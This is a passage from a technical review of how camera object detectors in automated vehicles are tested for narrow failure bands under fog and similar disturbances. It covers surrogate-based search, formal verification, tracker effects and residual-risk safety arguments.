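Choosing the next test adaptively can make this worse. If the tester always picks the strength where the surrogate model is least sure whether the detector will pass, the tests will gather around 0.70. This makes sense for estimating how often a system fails. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) explains that surrogates tend to misclassify points near the boundary, which biases the estimate. However, testing near 0.70 does not help reveal a separate band in haze.

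Surrogates can represent separate failure regions once tests have landed in them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) presents a method that searches for varied failures and recovered both failure regions in an artificial two-parameter problem. When the number of initial samples was varied, starting with 50 produced the most failures and the greatest variety, while the choice among 5, 10 and 20 made little difference. A tester looking for a narrow failure band would do well to spend a good part of the budget on evenly spread tests and to try a shorter length scale before trusting the surrogate's confidence estimates.

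### Proving that no failure exists

Formal verification is the only method in this section that can show there is no band. The software proves that the network gives the right answer for every input in a specified set, returns an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time.

In the Airbus study of a network that classifies objects near a taxiing aircraft, Elboher and colleagues turn the disturbance into part of the network. For brightness, they add an input b and a new first layer that computes

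new pixel = original pixel + b

for every pixel. The original pixels stay fixed, and b may take any value between −β and β. For contrast, the new layer computes

new pixel = μ + c × (original pixel − μ)

where μ is a fixed grey and c may vary between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. A proof then covers every one of the infinitely many values in the interval, so no band inside it can escape, however narrow.

The simple fog filter uses the contrast formula, with μ as the grey of the fog and c as 1 minus the fog strength. Letting c range from 0.4 to 1 therefore covers every fog strength from 0 to 60%. If the network is small enough, a single proof could replace the one-parameter fog sweep on a given image.

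A small example shows how verifiers work. Suppose a network's score at strength s is

score = 0.9 − max(0, 10s) + max(0, 10s − 0.1)

On the interval from 0 to 0.2, the middle term can be as large as 2 and the last as small as 0. If the verifier treats them separately, it gets a lower limit of −1.1 for the score and can't rule out a failure. So it splits the problem at s = 0.01. Below that, the last term is 0 and the score is at least 0.8. Above it, the two terms almost cancel, leaving a score of exactly 0.8. The score therefore never drops below a cut-off of 0.5.

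Every unit that might switch on or off can require such a split, which can make verification very slow. The Airbus network has about 8,000 of these units and takes greyscale images of only 32 × 32 pixels. Elboher and colleagues verified only the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that the network classified correctly.

They proved that a contrast change of up to 10% never altered the answer for 1,103 of the 1,145 images. The number fell to 839 for changes of up to 50% and to 241 for changes of up to 90%. Most of these proofs took at most a few minutes on average, because only one number varies. When each pixel could vary independently by up to 5% of the brightness scale, the verifier proved 235 of 1,097 images safe, found errors in 325, and left the rest undecided, even though it could spend more than six hours on a single question. A fog sweep with a fixed scene is much closer to the contrast case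 than to the per-pixel case.

The binary search that Elboher and colleagues used on the worst case would stop at our detector's first failure, at 0.02. But the range of the added input doesn't have to start at zero, so a tester could try to verify the interval from 0.11 to 0.69 separately. A proof that the detector doesn't fail anywhere in that interval, together with a failure at 0.05, would establish that the detector fails and then recovers.

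Such proofs are not yet feasible for the detectors in most cars. *ROSAR* (2024), a study of sonar object detection, calls verification of full-size detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases. A detector also outputs many candidate boxes with several scores each, so the property to prove is harder to specify than it is for a classifier.

Verification tools are improving. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools tested on 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports many kinds of network, and its developers say a new technique cut both problem size and computing time by more than half for one type of problem. But the competition's version of the YOLO detector has a much smaller network than the original and uses images of 52 × 52 pixels, too small to contain our 100-pixel-high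 pedestrian. Another tool, NNV, now offers a method for larger networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Work on networks that locate particular points on an object shows similar limits. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) handled contrast changes of 1% and brightness changes of 2 on a scale of 255, and larger changes took longer. A proof up to 1% would fall just short of our detector's band, which begins at 2%. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) shrank the problem about a thousandfold when an obstruction lay beside the object, but only about a hundredfold when it covered part of the object. Testers care most about the second case, such as a parked van hiding half of a pedestrian.

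The disturbance must also have a usable formula. The formula for fog that thickens with distance is not linear in a single parameter, so the simple added layer isn't enough. Real mud on a lens has no exact formula. Each proof covers only one image, so 1,103 proofs don't guarantee anything about a new image of a pedestrian.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it assumes | Cost in the experiments | Can it find a narrow band at low strength? | Can it show that no band exists? |
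|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | The probabilities of the disturbances are realistic | 90 minutes per scene | Yes, if weak disturbances are allowed and likely, but it may keep returning to one kind of failure | No |
| Search for minimal disturbances | Detection gets worse gradually near a failure | 20,000 detector runs per image, ten times over | Yes, and it favours the lower edge, but a sudden failure is easy to miss | No |
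| Semi-concrete scenarios with random values | The ranges include the band | 5 to 80 simulations per test set | By chance, with better odds than a fixed level outside the band | No, though random passes limit its likely size |
| Surrogate model | Results vary smoothly between tests | 100 samples in one test | Only if a test lands in or near it | No, and it may wrongly suggest that there is none |
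| Formal verification | The formula matches the disturbance and the network is small enough | Often minutes per question for contrast, up to hours for noise | Yes, within the specified interval | Yes, for one image and one interval |

For a full-size detector, random sampling and a search for minimal disturbances seem the best starting points, because both can test weak disturbances without assuming that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher strength. After each failure, the tester can hold the scene constant and vary the strength in fine steps above and below the failure point. This takes a few dozen extra runs and shows whether the detector recovers as the strength increases, which none of the searches checks by itself.

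## From a missed detection to a hazard and a safety claim

Most of the tests described so far evaluate a detector one image at a time. A car's camera takes many images a second, and engineers design the software that uses the detector's output to tolerate an occasional miss. Whoever writes the safety case therefore has to explain when misses become dangerous and how often that may happen.

### When missed frames add up

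A detector usually passes its results to a *tracker*, which keeps a list of objects from earlier frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, she stays on the list and the car keeps braking. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), the tracker drops a stopped car ahead from its list after nine consecutive misses, and a motion calculation shows that five more misses lead to a crash.

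Elsewhere, the same case study assumes a speed of 40 km/h and 10 frames per second, so the car travels 1.11 metres between frames. Nine misses then last 0.9 seconds and 10 metres, and fourteen last 1.4 seconds and 15.6 metres. At 30 frames per second, fourteen misses would last less than half a second, so the counts apply only to this system.

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so a detector's misses tend to come in runs. If it instead missed 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing fourteen particular frames in a row would be 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion.

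A failure band can produce such a run. The example detector from the section on monotonic failure misses the pedestrian when fog removes between 2 and 10% of her contrast, but detects her in thicker fog. Uniform fog removes less of her contrast as the car gets closer, so the loss falls through this range during the approach. If detection depends only on lost contrast, the detector misses her for that part of the approach. The table assumes the car travels at 40 km/h without braking.

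| Visibility | Misses begin at | Misses end at | Misses in a row | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 11 m | 2 m | about 8 | Keeps her |
| 500 m | 18 m | 3 m | about 13 | Drops her |
| 1,000 m | 35 m | 7 m | about 26 | Drops her |

The thinnest fog, with 1,000 metres of visibility, is the most dangerous. The detector first detects the pedestrian at 40 metres but loses her at 35. The tracker drops her at about 25 metres, and the detector doesn't detect her again until 7 metres, too late for the car to stop.

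The tester can also base the spacing between levels on how long the detector must miss the pedestrian before the tracker drops her. At this visibility, her contrast loss changes by about 0.3 percentage points per metre. The tracker drops her only after 10 metres of misses, so a band narrower than about 3 percentage points would do no harm on this approach. In clearer air the loss changes more slowly, so narrower bands can do harm. If a parameter stays constant during the approach, as the sun's elevation does, even a very narrow band can be dangerous because the car never leaves it.

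### A stop sign in 2,028 scenarios

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested detection over a car's whole approach to a stop sign. They simulated the car driving at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) and ran five detectors on the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. They set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and then averaged the five confidence values.

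To pass, the mean confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign:

stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a reaction time of one second and a friction of 0.75, for dry asphalt, the stopping distance is about 25.8 metres, and the simulations used 25.55. On wet asphalt, with a friction of 0.25, the car would need 50.7 metres, but the team used the dry distance even in heavy rain. A detector could therefore pass in the rain by detecting the sign from 30 metres away, too late for the car to stop before it.

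In another respect the criterion is strict, because if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94 to make up for it. Vassilev and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold for this scenario and don't offer it as a general safety benchmark.

The first set of tests combined five weather parameters, each at three levels, with four degrees of occlusion, which gives 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. The weather parameters were cloud, rain and fog, each set to 0, 33.33 or 66.67%, and the sun's direction and height. The second set, of 1,056 scenarios, extended the weather to the simulator's full range and added obstacles such as trees and poles, as well as signs with graffiti or altered colours.

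With a clear view in good weather, the mean confidence rose steadily and passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance. The team says only that "a significant portion" of scenarios gave robust results. Fog and a low sun degraded detection the most. YOLOv8's average confidence fell with each increase in fog at every degree of occlusion, but each average combines 81 scenarios, so confidence could still have risen with thicker fog in some cases.

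The team describes eight failures in detail:

| Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence became adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hides the sign | about 0 | under 13.55 m |
| Night, heavy rain, ambulance | about 0 | 12.55 m |
| Day, heavy rain, some cloud, ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Night, heavy cloud, some rain and fog, ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
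| Heavy rain, 57% fog, low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Glare, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| 71% fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

Two of the rows suggest that detection may recover in stronger fog. At the stopping distance, the detectors did worse on the altered sign in 71% fog than in clear air, as expected. But their confidence reached 0.75 at 11 to 12 metres in the fog, while in clear air it settled at a high value only at about 8 metres. This is weak evidence, because the sun was also lower in the foggy scenario, and first reaching 0.75 is not the same as settling at a high value. A tester looking for a failure band could still start by placing the car 10 metres from this sign and varying only the fog.

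### Confidence that rises and falls

The criterion also requires that once the mean has reached 0.75 outside the stopping distance, it does not fall below 0.75 again as the car approaches. Ideally it keeps rising, but this is not required. Vassilev and colleagues worry that a sudden drop could make the planning software break off a braking manoeuvre.

Their main example from the first set is the night-time approach in heavy rain with an ambulance in the way. The mean confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, and reached 0.75 about a metre later. The team calls this a violation of the second part. Strictly, the scenario had already failed the first, because the mean was close to zero at the stopping distance.

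A real test car did violate the second part. It approached a stop sign at 10 mph, with a person standing partly in front of the sign, and the human driver slowed to about 5 mph. The mean passed 0.75 at 28 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, and recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Travelling the three metres between the drop and the recovery takes 0.7 seconds at 10 mph and 1.3 seconds at 5 mph, or 7 and 13 frames at 10 frames per second. If a detector had missed the sign over that whole stretch, the tracker in the stopped-car example would have kept the sign at the higher speed and dropped it at the lower one.

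In a second real drive, at 25 mph, the mean stayed near zero until the car was inside its stopping distance, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. All five detectors missed the sign at first, so agreement between detectors is poor evidence that they are right.

These reversals happened as distance changed, not as the perturbation grew stronger. In the night-time example, the rain stayed at 66.67% while the sign grew larger in the image and the ambulance hid a changing part of it. The dip doesn't show that the detectors would have done better in heavier rain at the same spot. To test that, a tester has to keep the car's position fixed and vary the rain.

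A band over strength can cause a reversal over distance, as with the pedestrian in haze. But a reversal over distance doesn't imply a band over strength, because a pole may hide a sign from one particular distance in any weather.

### What three fog levels leave untested

The 972 scenarios form 324 groups of three that differ only in fog. A group can reveal a failure band only if the band contains the middle fog level, 33.33%, because identifying a band requires a success on both sides of the failure. No scenario has fog between 0 and 33.33%. By the earlier gap calculation, a band eight percentage points wide has a 24% chance of containing a tested level.

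The second set probably used finer levels. Its reported fog densities of 57.14% and 71.43% equal 4/7 and 5/7, which suggests steps of one seventh. The lowest fog density above zero would then be about 14%, so the set would still lack thin mist.

Vassilev and colleagues say the levels are coarse because they chose to run every combination. Adding fog at 5, 10 and 20% would double the first set to 1,944 scenarios. They suggest sampling at random, or searching near the most sensitive scenarios. They measure sensitivity by how much the detectors disagree, so such a search could overlook cases like the 25 mph drive, in which all five detectors missed the sign.

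### Acceptance criteria and residual risk

ISO 21448 requires a developer to judge whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. The *acceptance criterion* is the limit on that risk. The *validation target* is the test result that the developer needs in order to argue that the system stays within the limit.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through ISO's example of an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The criterion is that it may do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate the developer takes from traffic statistics. The validation target is a distance driven without any such event:

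distance = −ln(α) / A

A is the accepted number of events per kilometre, and α is the largest acceptable chance that a system worse than the limit passes by luck. If A is one event per million kilometres, the system must drive 3.0 million kilometres without an event for 95% confidence (α = 0.05), or 4.6 million for 99%. If an event occurs, the system fails the test. The developer can't simply keep driving to make up for it, because each extension gives a system worse than the limit another chance to pass.

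Road tests expose the car to fog in its natural proportions, without anyone choosing levels. A sweep of 80 simulated runs has no direct equivalent in kilometres, so the developer has to split the rate into two factors:

rate of hazardous misses = rate of the triggering situation × probability of a hazardous miss in that situation

Suppose the limit is one serious injury per 100 million kilometres, and one hazardous miss in 100 causes such an injury. The detector can then have at most one hazardous miss per million kilometres. If the car meets a pedestrian crossing in haze or fog once every 1,000 kilometres, at most one such crossing in 1,000 can involve a hazardous miss.

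A developer who tests at 0, 20, 40 and 60% fog and finds no failures may set the probability of a miss to zero. But if a tenth of these crossings fall inside the detector's failure band, and it misses the pedestrian for long enough to create a hazard each time, the true rate is one hazardous miss per 10,000 kilometres, a hundred times the limit.

Testing at randomly chosen fog densities, drawn as often as they occur on the road, would give a usable bound. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the limit of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the developer also knows the rate of foggy crossings with only 95% confidence, the combined result holds with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that either estimate is wrong is at most 10%.

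A published risk estimate shows how much can depend on the gaps between levels. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024) shortened a simulated car's lidar range in steps and calculated risk as the product of exposure, the share of hazardous runs and a severity factor.

| Lidar range | Exposure to this limit or a worse one | Share of runs that were hazardous | Estimated risk |
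|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 36.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 45 m | 13.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5.0% | 0.66 | 0.00040 |
| 20 m | 1.8% | 1 | 0.00070 |
| 15 m | 0.7% | 1 | 0.00026 |

The hazards begin somewhere between 45 and 30 metres. If they begin just below 45 metres, the car is exposed to them almost 13.5% of the time. If they begin at 30 metres, the exposure is 5%. The choice of starting distance therefore changes the exposure by a factor of up to 2.7.

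An untested gap among the mild range limits could matter more, because these are more common. The exposure figures follow an exponential curve, which puts 63% of exposure between 80 and 60 metres. If the curve also holds between the levels, a failure band from 72 to 68 metres would account for about 12% of exposure, more than twice the share of all ranges of 30 metres and below. Such a band is unlikely for a lidar whose range is simply cut short, but a trained camera detector in fog could well have one.

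The crash rate also depends on how a detector's misses cluster, which a developer can measure only on sequences of frames. Salvi and colleagues estimate that their detector misses something in 23% of frames, and assume one stopped car every 500 metres. Together these give 0.00051 crashes per frame, or 18 an hour. The rate is this high because they deliberately assume that every missed frame ends in a crash, which leaves out the tracker. If a crash took fourteen misses in a row and the misses were independent, the same detector would lead to about one crash in ten million hours.

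### Five premises behind the safety claim

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a template for the part of a safety case that connects tests of the perception component to the safety of the vehicle. The template connects them through *hazardous misperception patterns*, which are kinds of perception error that can lead to harm, such as missing a stopped car fourteen times in a row. Salvi and colleagues used this template for their estimate.

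A developer who argues that the component is safe over a range because it passed at every point of a sweep needs five premises:

1. The range includes the conditions that the car will meet.
2. The levels are close enough together.
3. The detector behaves predictably between levels.
4. The simulation is realistic.
5. Results for the component carry over to the vehicle.

All five have to be true. Someone who is 95% sure of each can only count on being at least 75% sure of the conclusion, again because the chances of error can add up, here to 25%.

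The first premise fails if nobody listed the condition that matters, or if a limit is in the wrong place. A developer can answer that the claim covers only the listed conditions, and that a monitor in the car will detect when the car leaves them. But reliable monitors are hard to build. The one Salvi and colleagues built raised false alarms on only 3% of images in their test, but it prevented none of the hazardous misses. A neural network in the same role prevented about 85% of them, but raised false alarms on 77% of images.

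Their data also show that ranking conditions by how severe they look is risky. They classed the detector as reliable on snowy city streets by day but unreliable on one group of overcast city streets by day. The scenes were different, so the result is not a failure band, but a developer who assumed snow was harder would have excluded the wrong condition.

Critics of the second premise can point out that there is no agreed standard for "close enough". Betschinske and colleagues searched the literature for coverage thresholds and found none. The developer can instead derive a spacing from the vehicle, as with the 3-percentage-point spacing for the pedestrian in haze. That works for one parameter at a time, but not for a fine grid over several.

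The third premise is the weakest. Betschinske and colleagues report that the assumption of smooth results between levels "does not generally hold", and that a survey of the field found no way to assure it. Detectors do get steadily worse on average as fog thickens, but the average can hide a range of fog densities where they fail. It would be better to give up the premise and draw the levels at random, which supports a claim such as "fewer than one crossing in 1,000 goes wrong". For a small enough network, a formal proof can cover the gaps between levels instead.

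Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator isn't photorealistic, simplifies the weather and leaves out the motion blur of a real camera. Betschinske and colleagues add that small errors in a model can grow as they pass through the system. Vassilev's team at NIST defends its simulations by noting that its two real drives showed the same kinds of failure. This is a good reason to take simulated failures seriously, but a safety claim depends on the scenarios the system passed, and the real drives can't confirm those because both ended in failure. The developer would have to repeat a sample of the passed scenarios with a real camera, since a system that passes in simulation may not pass in real conditions. In the on-road perturbation study, for instance, a car that coped with artificial raindrops failed with real ones.

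The fifth premise can fail in either direction. When Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added random points to the lidar data, the car behaved hazardously from a density of 0.75% but collided only at 5.97%, so a perception fault need not cause a crash. But a detector that finds the pedestrian in 98% of all frames could still cause one if its misses fall in one unbroken run.

Hazardous misperception patterns are the best answer to this problem because they let the developer test the component for the errors that would hurt someone. They help only if the list of patterns is complete, which Salvi and colleagues had to assume. For the pedestrian in haze, the tester could simulate the car's whole approach at many visibilities, starting with nearly clear air, and record the longest run of consecutive misses in each simulation.
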